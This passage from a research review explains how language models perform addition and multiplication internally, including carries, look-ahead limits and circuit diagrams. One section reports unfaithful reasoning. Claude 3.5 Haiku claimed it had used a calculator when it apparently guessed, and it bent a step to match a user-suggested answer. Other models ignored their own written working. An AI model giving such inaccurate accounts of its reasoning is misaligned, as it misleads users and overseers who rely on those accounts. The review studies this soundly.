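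To test the groups, they copied their activity from one sum to another. In 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity in 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first. The table gives the percentage of additions in which such a swap produced exactly the intended answer:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
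|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These models write a three-digit answer as a single token, so the output format doesn't require them to handle the digits separately. Even where a swap didn't change the answer, it mostly raised the probability of the intended number and left other combinations of digits unlikely. However, the table shows results for the definition of each group that worked best, and the success rates for the largest model are low.

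The groups are also far larger than the sets of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to one of the three groups, compared with the 1.5% that were enough to produce the answer. Many neurons in the groups probably respond to a column's digits without contributing much to the answer.

Some of the neurons that best distinguish the columns follow rules that suit their group. For example, one neuron for even sums is in the units group, and one for sums from 900 to 999 is in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a rule that appears to be about a range may be about a digit, but they checked only a small sample of neurons by eye.

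Their main experiments can't fully distinguish between the two descriptions because none of the sums involved a carry. Without carries, the hundreds digit of the answer is the sum of the two hundreds digits, so a neuron that adds that column would behave like one that estimates the size of the whole sum. Haiku's last-digit and size paths could therefore produce much the same pattern as separate columns.

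### The order of events

Several of these studies examined Llama 3 8B or its Instruct version, which both have 32 layers. Together they give a rough timetable for what happens at the last position before the answer:

| Layers | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 14 | A probe can tell whether the larger number comes first, second, or the two are equal | Probes, Yan |
| 15 and 16 | Attention brings in the second number, then the first | Interventions, Nikankin and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues |
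| 15 to 24 | Groups of neurons produce the digits of the answer | Interventions, Baeumel and colleagues |
| 16 to 19 | Probes become able to read the sum | Probes, Yan |
| 23 to 31 | The right answer first becomes the most likely token | Logit lens, Yan |

The first row is slightly puzzling. Comparing the numbers requires some information about both, but the heads that matter for the answer bring the numbers in only at layers 15 and 16. Perhaps some information arrives earlier but has little effect on the answer.

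Yan proposes a further stage, in which the model first represents the sum as a whole and separates it into digits only in the last layers. The evidence for this order is weak. The probes for the whole sum worked by layer 19, but they only had to distinguish ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, so they were in effect detecting the units digit. The probes for individual digits became reliable only around layer 28, but they had fewer training examples and sums from a much wider range, so the gap between the layers may come from the probes.

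The gap between the sum and the output token is easier to explain. The logit lens detects an answer only in the form the output layer uses, and the later layers seem to convert it to that form. In 45% of Yan's examples, the correct token first became the top prediction at layer 30.

This timing suggests why a model can do only a few dependent operations in one pass. If a sum isn't ready until about layer 19, any operation that needs it has to use the remaining layers, and many of the neurons that add are in earlier layers. Haiku can evidently do both the addition and the multiplication in (4 + 5) × 3 in one pass, but a longer chain would need another pass through the layers.

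## How does a step handle the carry, and where does it go wrong?

Most of the sums in the last section had answers short enough to fit in a single token. A longer answer takes several passes, and a model that writes the highest digit first has to allow for carries from columns it has not reached yet. With a scratchpad, the model avoids this difficulty by writing out every carry.

### Carries in small trained models

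The one-layer transformer that Quirke and Barez trained on five-digit sums uses three attention heads to work out each digit. For the thousands digit of the answer, the heads divide the work by column:

| Column the head reads | What it passes on | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | The last digit of the column sum | 10 |
| Hundreds | Whether the column sum is at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10 | 3 |
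| Tens | Whether the column sum is at least 10 | 2 |

This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and the MLP layer only has to store the right digit for each. Quirke and Barez did not test whether the MLP layer does this, but they did test the heads. When they replaced the output of the head for the thousands column with its average, the loss on the column sums rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

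For each column, the heads cover only that column and the two to its right, so a carry from further away has no effect. The model can do 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units crosses one column that sums to 9. It is unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry crosses two such columns. Random numbers rarely produce such cascades, so the model's average loss is still low.

Quirke and colleagues found that extra training examples with cascades made one-layer models learn faster but didn't make them more accurate. Adding attention heads didn't help either, but adding a second layer did. They trained 46 small models, nearly all with two or more layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, using training data with many cascades. Of these, 29 got fewer than ten questions wrong in a million.

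The accurate models treat a column that sums to 9 as uncertain until the columns to its right determine whether it carries. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the tens and hundreds both sum to 9, and the carry from the units makes both of them carry. Carry information from neighbouring columns can be combined in any order, so a network doesn't need a separate layer for every column the carry crosses.

Quirke and colleagues found the components for this method in all 27 accurate models that could add. In one five-digit model with 152 components, they kept only the 48 they had identified and replaced the rest with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random 48 instead. In four models they also copied in activity from a question that differed only in the deciding carry, and exactly the digits that depend on that carry changed. They could not show which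 component selects the deciding column, and they do not claim that large models use the same method.

Multiplication needs larger carries than addition. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes a small model for four-digit products that reached 89% accuracy with spaces between the digits and 1% without. At the space before a digit, the model's internal state lies on a ring, and its angle on the ring depends on the incoming carry.

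To test whether the model uses this state, the researchers paired problems whose column sums were nearly always the same but whose carries differed, 5 in one and 10 in the other. They copied the state at that space from one problem to the other. For one of the middle digits, copying it after the fifth of six layers made the model produce the digit implied by the new carry in up to 84% of cases. Because the column sums nearly always matched, the copied state could hold either the carry or the column's total. The model's remaining errors were almost all off by one and mostly in the two middle digits. When it wrote out its steps, it got every product right.

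### How far ahead language models look

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) report in *The Lookahead Limitation* that some general language models look only one column ahead. They tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit per token, on sums of three-digit numbers. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, probes could read the tens digit of the answer fairly well, but got the units digit right less than 24% of the time.

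A rule that looks only at the tens column is enough to get the hundreds digit of 147 + 293. The tens sum to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255 the tens sum to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units, which the rule ignores. The right answer is 402, but a model that predicts no carry begins with a 3.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97% to 98% and Mistral 95% to 97%, depending on whether the prompt included a solved example. But they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely in their calculation. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so guessing in those cases would give about 95%. Gemma did better than that, so it probably gets some information from the units, but not enough to be reliable.

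The errors occurred where the rule predicts. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying, and the models had trouble with the hundreds digit only in the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, had a similar limit on six-digit sums. Its first token was usually right when the carry came from the hundreds column, just to its right, but was much less accurate when the carry started in the tens and crossed a hundreds column that summed to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

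Adding more numbers makes uncertain columns more common. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the outgoing carry is uncertain whenever the column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. That happens three times in ten with random digits. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, and slightly more than predicted with eight or more numbers. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, which might look further ahead.

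### The carry as a continuous quantity

A model might also estimate the carry from all the columns to the right, with less precision for columns further away. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that Qwen3-4B does this. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and had it answer each one directly. It got the complete answer right for 28% of the sums in their test set.

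They define the *carry potential* of a column as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the column sum immediately to the right, r₂ the next one, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens sum to 14 and the units to 11:

Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The carry is therefore 1. The hundreds digits sum to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, so the answer is 651. One can also get the potential by dropping the hundreds digits and adding what remains: 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds.

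In Wen and colleagues' account, the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. They assume that the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The carry is wrong if the error pushes the estimate past a whole number. If d is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of this is

P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

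In 199 + 258 + 339 = 796, the last two digits of the three numbers add up to 196, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.96 and the carry should be 1. An upward error of 0.04 is enough to reach 2, and with σ = 0.05 that is 0.8 standard deviations. Q(0.8) is 0.21 and the other term is practically zero, so the model would write 8 instead of 7 in the hundreds place about 21% of the time.

For Qwen3-4B, the value of σ that best fits the errors is about 0.05 when adding three numbers, 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. The formula then gives these probabilities of a wrong carry:

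| Carry potential | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | Practically 0 | Below 0.01% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.96 | 21% | 37% | 44% |

As predicted, off-by-one errors were common when the potential was close to 1 or 2 and rare around 0.5 and 1.5. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. At the digit position that Wen and colleagues studied most closely, 93% of errors were off by one. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, though it did not hold for the first and last digits of an answer.

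This account is compatible with a limited look-ahead. One unit in the next column changes the potential by 0.1, which is twice the noise when σ is 0.05, but one unit in the column after that changes it by only 0.01. A model with this much noise can therefore read the next column fairly well and the one after it only roughly, and columns further away have almost no effect.

If the errors come from the carry, the model should still have the right column sum when it writes a wrong digit. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum from the final layer, and another to read the carry potential. When the model's digit didn't fit the two readings, they replaced it with the digit that did. With a tolerance of 0.1 for the potential, this raised single-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. Without the tolerance, it corrected 44% of the wrong digits but made 6% of the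 right ones wrong.

They then replaced one of the two probed values with the true value. With the true carry and the probe's column sum, 96.0% of digits were correct, but only 90.5% were with the true column sum and the probe's carry. So the carry was harder to read than the column sum, which fits their explanation. But these probes are small neural networks trained on the correct values, and may do some of the calculation themselves.

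Wen and colleagues also pushed the final-layer state from the cluster for one carry towards the cluster for the next, and the written digit changed. States near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is weak evidence that the model uses a carry signal, because we would expect pushing a state that produces a 4 towards states that produce a 5 to turn the 4 into a 5 anyway.

Attempts to change the carry inside a language model have mostly failed in one study. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo 3 7B as it added numbers with written reasoning. Probes could read incoming and outgoing carries from the model's activity. Dalton then took pairs of sums that differed in one carry and used a method that learns which part of the internal state to swap between them. In the fully trained model, the swap produced exactly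 the predicted answer in 8 of 64 pairs. Copying the state at the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced it. The carry may be spread over many places or stored in a form that these methods miss, so the failures don't show that the model ignores it.

### Long sums in commercial models

In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google looked for the same errors in much larger models. They asked for the sum of two random numbers with the instruction "Write just the answer", using 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further, though not steadily, as the numbers got longer. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually calculated the sum with a short program. It made mistakes when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

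Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a *misalignment*, the model shifts one of the numbers. For example, the sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. In a *close carry* error, the model carries from a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9, or fails to carry from one whose total is 10. The carry potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in exactly these cases, so we would expect errors there from Wen and colleagues' formula.

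| Model | Can it reason before answering? | Digits per token | Errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Optional | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Optional | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Bie and colleagues call the models they tested reasoning models but don't report how much each one reasoned before it answered. The scores therefore don't cleanly measure how well the models answer directly or how well they could do with full working. All the models are from 2024 or 2025.

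The size of the shift depends on the tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. Both shifts equal the length of one full token, so the cause may be an error in counting tokens. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so at other lengths the last token has only one or two digits.

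Models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall than models with longer tokens, perhaps because each number then has three times as many tokens to keep track of. Tokens of mixed length may cause some errors, and longer tokens may prevent others.

Close carry errors behaved largely as if they were independent of one another. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were roughly what a fixed chance of error at every close carry would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models did better than this at the last close carry. About one column in five is a close carry, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 20. A model that got each one right 99% of the time would get all of them right in only 82% of such sums.

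### Wrong digits in multiplication

Multiplication errors need a different explanation. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (*Close enough?*, October 2026) tried the carry-potential formula on Qwen3.5-2B's answers to two-digit multiplications. It fitted worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. One likely reason is that the potential covers a much wider range in multiplication. It stays below 3 in sums of three numbers but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. The model also has to work out the products before adding them, so it can make other kinds of error.

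Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at nearly 17,000 products, with factors of up to four digits. Qwen3.5-2B wrote a wrong tens digit 3,542 times. In 92.7% of these cases, the wrong digit was even when the right one was even, or odd when it was odd. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have this property, so random errors would do so 44.4% of the time. The effect was much weaker or absent in other models:

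| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, which fits the Fourier features that other researchers have found. More specifically, a component with period 20, like the one in Llama's sums, could produce such errors, because an answer with the right units digit and a tens digit that is off by an even amount is still correct modulo 20. Neither explanation has direct support, because Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers.

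Carries seem to matter more in the higher columns. Of Qwen3.5-2B's errors, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. Its wrong answers differed from the right ones by an average of 1.1%. It can get the size of an answer nearly right and still write a wrong digit, like the language models that add size and remainder separately.

### How errors add up

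Writing out the steps makes each one easier but creates more places for an error. If a chain has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(all steps right) = pⁿ

With 20 steps at 99%, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*:

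number of steps = ln s / ln p

The last column of the table uses *s* = 50%.

| Accuracy per step | All right after 20 steps | All right after 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

When single steps are already highly accurate, a small improvement allows much longer chains. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% allows chains ten times as long with the same chance of an error.

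A chain of n steps, each correct with probability p, does better than a direct answer when pⁿ is greater than the accuracy of the direct answer. If a model gets 1% of direct answers right, the steps in a 20-step chain need to be only about 80% accurate for the chain to do better. If it gets 90.6% right, as Qwen3.5-397B did with products of two four-digit numbers, the steps have to be more than 99.5% accurate. Written steps therefore help most with problems that a model rarely gets right directly, and they can lower accuracy on easy ones.

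Errors also compound when a model answers a long sum directly, because it has to get every digit right. A model that looked one column ahead and guessed the carry when that column summed to 9 would get about one digit in 20 wrong, so it would get a 20-digit sum right only a little more than a third of the time. A scratchpad requires more operations per column, but the model no longer has to guess the carry.

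Better steps measurably helped Olmo 3 7B. Dalton compared versions of the model from three stages of its training on sums of two, four and six digits. Only the last version did clearly better when it wrote out its reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points on problems where it finished its answer both with and without reasoning. When Dalton gave each version the reasoning that another had written, all three did best with the last version's reasoning. The versions were about equally good at using a chain but differed in how well they wrote one. However, the last version often failed to finish its reasoning on six-digit sums, an error that the formula leaves out.

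The formula's assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful too. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the value, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. Nearly all the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If the error rate were constant, its accuracy per step would have to be below about 95.5%.

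The models became less accurate over successive turns, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues made a chosen proportion of the earlier totals wrong, then measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. The model made new errors more often when the history contained more errors, even though it only had to add to the latest total, whether or not that total was right. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, but were less accurate when the history contained errors.

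Reasoning before each reply removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to reach right answers rather than continue a text plausibly, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their input. When the researchers removed earlier turns from the history of models that didn't reason, those models also became less prone to repeat their mistakes.

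Sinha and colleagues also gave the models many words at once and asked for the total in one reply. They measured how many words each model could handle while still getting at least 80% of totals right. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 values, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps and still reach 80%. But it may well have corrected some mistakes, and a model can add the values in separate groups, so the real error rate per step could be higher.

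### When checking helps

A model that checks its steps can escape the formula, because an error no longer has to ruin the answer. Let *c* be the share of wrong results that the check corrects, and *f* the share of right results that it spoils. The accuracy of a step after checking is

p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

If *p* = 0.99, a check that corrects half the errors and introduces no new ones raises the accuracy of each step to 0.995. The chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises from 82% to 90%.

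False alarms can easily cancel this gain, and the more accurate the model already is, the fewer it takes to do so. Wen and colleagues' probe check, without tolerance, corrected 44% of wrong digits but made 6% of right ones wrong. This slightly improved a model that got 86% of digits right. For a model that gets 99% right, the same rates would lower its accuracy to 93.5% and its chance of completing 20 steps correctly to 26%.

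Asking a model to recheck its work doesn't guarantee that it will fix its errors. Whenever a probe disagreed with a digit Qwen3-4B had produced, Wen and colleagues told the model that the digit looked incorrect and had it redo the step. This corrected fewer than one in a thousand of its errors. In Sinha and colleagues' task, prompting the model to verify its answers did not fully stop past errors from causing new ones. Majority voting over several answers let models handle only slightly more steps.

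Starting again works better in theory. If a model succeeds 82% of the time and can always tell when it has failed, a second attempt raises its chance of success to about 97%, provided the attempts fail independently. But a carry potential of 1.96 is just as close to 2 the second time, so a model that redoes the sum in the same way is likely to have trouble at the same column. Writing the carry down or adding the columns in a different order changes the calculation that failed.

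## What about a single step is still unexplained?

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, with separate paths for the last digit and the size of the answer.

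Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its way of adding through many small adjustments to its parameters. More generally, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation in later forward passes, from a text that already contains the answer. Those passes may or may not use the internal state that produced the answer, and we can't tell from the wording of the explanation whether they do.

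### Written steps that the model did not use

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can help to produce it. But a line in a chain can also misreport what happened. Lindsey and colleagues traced three calculations that Haiku wrote out while solving problems:

| What Haiku had to find | What the diagram suggests |
|---|---|
| √0.64 | Haiku found the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423), with no hint | Haiku guessed, although it wrote that it had used a calculator |
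| cos(23423), after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | Haiku divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 |

In the third case, Haiku was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be 0.8 for the result to be 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755. When the researchers weakened the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at the new suggestion, whereas the square root came out as 8 whatever they suggested.

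The evidence that Haiku guessed is weaker, because it rests on finding no calculation in a diagram that is known to be incomplete. Haiku had no calculator, but it may have used some knowledge of cosines, for instance that they are often close to 1 or −1.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, measured how often models ignore their own working in a simpler task, multiplying two two-digit numbers. The prompt told the model to write two partial products and then their sum. The researchers changed each partial product in turn by up to 9 and let the model continue. If it wrote the correct sum of the changed numbers in either case, they concluded that it was using its working. Otherwise they put the answer down to direct recall. They trained a probe on these labels and applied it to new problems, with these results in percent:

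| Model | Working adds up, model used it | Working adds up, model didn't use it | Working doesn't add up, model used it | Neither | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 23.6 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 | 23.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 7.9 | 26.2 | 53.7 | 34.7 |

By this measure, more than a quarter of Qwen3-8B's consistent solutions had no effect on its answer. The true share could be lower. The probes were right on 83% to 91% of held-out examples, so some mismatches may be probe errors. "Direct recall" also includes every case in which the model failed to reach the changed total, even if it made an addition error or multiplied the original numbers again.

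Hong and colleagues then trained models with rewards for correct answers and for agreement between the written steps and the probe's reading. In multiplication, this made the models' calculations follow the written steps more often. In the study's other two tasks, which involved facts and misleading hints, it changed only what the models wrote.

It is harder to tell whether a model can describe its internal activity at all. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines two kinds of test that seemed to show some self-knowledge, neither of them about arithmetic. In one, the correct self-report was largely predictable from the input, and when it wasn't, models did no better than a baseline. In the other, researchers altered a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed, but models often gave the same report when only the prompt had changed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*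 (2025) explores whether models can learn to describe their own mechanisms, and whether they can do so better than another model. For now, researchers still have to check a model's account of its arithmetic against its internal activity.

### What a circuit diagram leaves out

The diagrams are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter.

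Each diagram describes a copy of the model in which features replace the MLP layers, and these copies are inexact. Ameisen and colleagues found that 30 million features reproduced the output of Haiku's MLP layers with a normalised error of 21.7%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%. When they ran the copy of the smaller model without corrections, its first choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence.

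The diagrams include corrections for these errors, but the corrections have no inputs, so the diagrams don't show where they come from. In one example, the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the input. Dropping the minor features typically leaves about a tenth of the features and loses another 20% of the behaviour explained.

A copy with the right output can still work differently inside. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the internal activity of the copy and of the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so a long path through a diagram is less certain than a single link. The direction of the effect in the copy drifted gradually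 from that in the original, but its size could become badly wrong.

The diagrams also take the attention patterns from the original model as given. For 36 + 59, a diagram can show that information about the 59 reaches the equals sign and what happens to it there, but not why the attention heads moved it there. Sometimes this leaves out the main part of the computation. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed little more than that Haiku wrote "B" because of the "B" in the question. It did not show how Haiku had picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns. This limitation would also matter for a scratchpad, where much of the work is finding the right digit to copy.

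Circuits made of ordinary neurons can appear more complete. Nikankin and colleagues found that their circuits in Llama 3 8B retained 96% of the model's performance on average. They calculated this from the score the model gave the right answer, using only short problems it had answered correctly. They therefore found nearly all the components needed for those answers, but the 96% doesn't measure how much they know about what each component does.

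People still have to interpret the parts, even with automatic methods. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model grouped and named the features in diagrams for about 200 sums. Only 12 of the 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were names like "digit tokens" or "year digits", although the groups scored well on standard measures of interpretability. *ADAG* (2026) had more success with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It grouped components by their behaviour across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found groups for even sums and for sums near 42.

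### Trigonometry or heuristics?

Yan divides earlier research on arithmetic in language models into work that finds algorithms and work that finds heuristics. The main proposals are Kantamneni and Tegmark's trigonometric method, in which a model rotates numbers around circles, and the "bag of heuristics" of Nikankin and colleagues.

If a model adds with circles, the neurons involved should receive input that repeats with the circles' periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, with a formula that combines straight lines with waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, these neurons kept about 75% of their usual performance. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, so a reasonable fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, but the most common periods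 were the expected ones.

Nobody has yet isolated the theory's central step, the trigonometry that turns two numbers' helices into the helix of their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest that the Clock method may be only one of several methods a model combines. The sum's helix had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLP layers multiply two transformed versions of their input. Models that process numbers digit by digit must also have some way to combine the digits.

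If the heuristic account is right, switching off the neurons for one rule should mainly affect problems to which that rule applies, and Nikankin and colleagues found that it does. But the account doesn't explain why the neurons follow these particular rules, and it doesn't cover the 9% of important neurons that matched none of them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns that people could recognise, and that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

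Several findings fit one account better than the other:

| Finding | Trigonometric method | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' inputs repeat with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Predicted | Allowed, but not predicted |
| Llama sometimes answers 114 when the internal sum is 14 | Expected if the circles with periods up to 100 dominate | Not predicted |
| Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 95 | Not covered | Covered |
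| Some neurons respond when both numbers in a subtraction are equal | Not covered | Covered |

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same calculation. Suppose that neuron 1 has activity a₁ and adds the vector d₁ to the residual stream in proportion to it, neuron 2 has a₂ and d₂, and so on. Let u be the vector that the output layer uses to score a particular answer. Ignoring later layers and a final rescaling, the neurons contribute

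u · (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …) = a₁(u · d₁) + a₂(u · d₂) + …

to that answer's score, where the dot measures how far two vectors point the same way. On the left, the neurons build one vector together, such as a point on a circle, and the output layer compares it with the answer. On the right, each neuron separately raises or lowers the answer's score, as in a bag of heuristics. The two sides are always equal.

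The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama can be described either as following simple rules or as representing the sum's position on a circle. For example, one neuron is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, but each group of neurons with the same period also points to a position on a circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes these groups as parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone but together determine the answer.

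The group for "sums near 42" in *ADAG* is another example. It was active for sums around 40 and around 140. Those two values are at the same point on a circle with period 100, whereas a rule about the size of the sum would not explain the activity around 140.

For short sums in Llama, the two accounts probably describe largely the same mechanism at different levels. This may not be true of all arithmetic, because the rules for equal numbers and for division have no obvious counterpart on the circles, and the later MLP layers don't simply add up what they receive. Nikankin and colleagues treat Llama's mistakes as evidence against a true algorithm, but a model could also make mistakes by carrying out an algorithm imprecisely.

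### Before and after the addition

A full explanation of how a model adds two numbers would still not explain how it recognises that it should add. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work the question of how Haiku recognises this in tables and journal citations.

Llama correctly answered 82% of Feucht and colleagues' questions about adding at most 12 months, and most of its errors came when it had to go past December. Puzzlingly, it couldn't do the same kind of calculation when asked explicitly for addition modulo 12. Something in a question about months makes the model convert the sum to a month, but a request for arithmetic modulo 12 apparently doesn't have a similar effect.

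A model also has to avoid writing an intermediate result, such as the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3, as its answer. Llama answered "February" rather than "14" when it received the 14 from an ordinary sum, so the rest of the question must affect how later layers use the number. Feucht and colleagues did not study those layers. Haiku's diagrams may be of limited help because they show only active features. If Haiku suppresses the 9 by switching some features off, the diagrams won't show those features.

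Multiplication is less well understood than addition. The helix was a much better substitute for a number's vector than a polynomial when GPT-J added, but only slightly better when it multiplied by 1.5. In that case the helix recovered 5.16 and the polynomial 4.84, while the full vector recovered 7.86. The parity-preserving errors in Qwen3.5-2B's products are only indirect evidence that periodic components play some part. Bai and colleagues explained much of how their two-layer model multiplies, but not how its MLP layers turn a pair of digits into their product.

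*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tries to identify which method a model prefers for a given product by comparing the model's loss on short descriptions of different methods. For instance, 49 × 51 is easy to work out as 50 × 50 − 1, while other products suit the column method. The comparison may show which description is most natural for a model, but the model could be using another method, since Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had not worked that way.

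Researchers know more about when arithmetic circuits appear in training than about how training builds them. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia 6.9B every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. At each point, neurons that followed the same rules at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all rule-following neurons. But the researchers started at step 23,000 because Pythia could already do arithmetic well by then, so they did not observe how the first rules formed. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) used probes to track the correct digit as another model trained. The digit became easier to distinguish from other tokens over time, but the probes did not show why.

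Finally, it isn't clear how far any of these findings apply to the most capable models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that attention passed information along and MLP layers combined it, but this division was clear only in models that were good at arithmetic. So mechanisms can differ between weak and strong models. Baeumel and colleagues' digit swaps also worked less often in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

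Haiku 3.5 is a commercial model, but a small one from October 2024. A much larger model such as Qwen3.5-397B may calculate with a larger version of the same mechanism or with a quite different one, and we can't tell which from experiments on small models.

### The nearest thing to a complete explanation

The fullest explanations concern tiny models that do modular addition. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of such a model's MLP layer, but not how the layer computes one from the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for a one-layer model that adds modulo 59 by the Pizza method.

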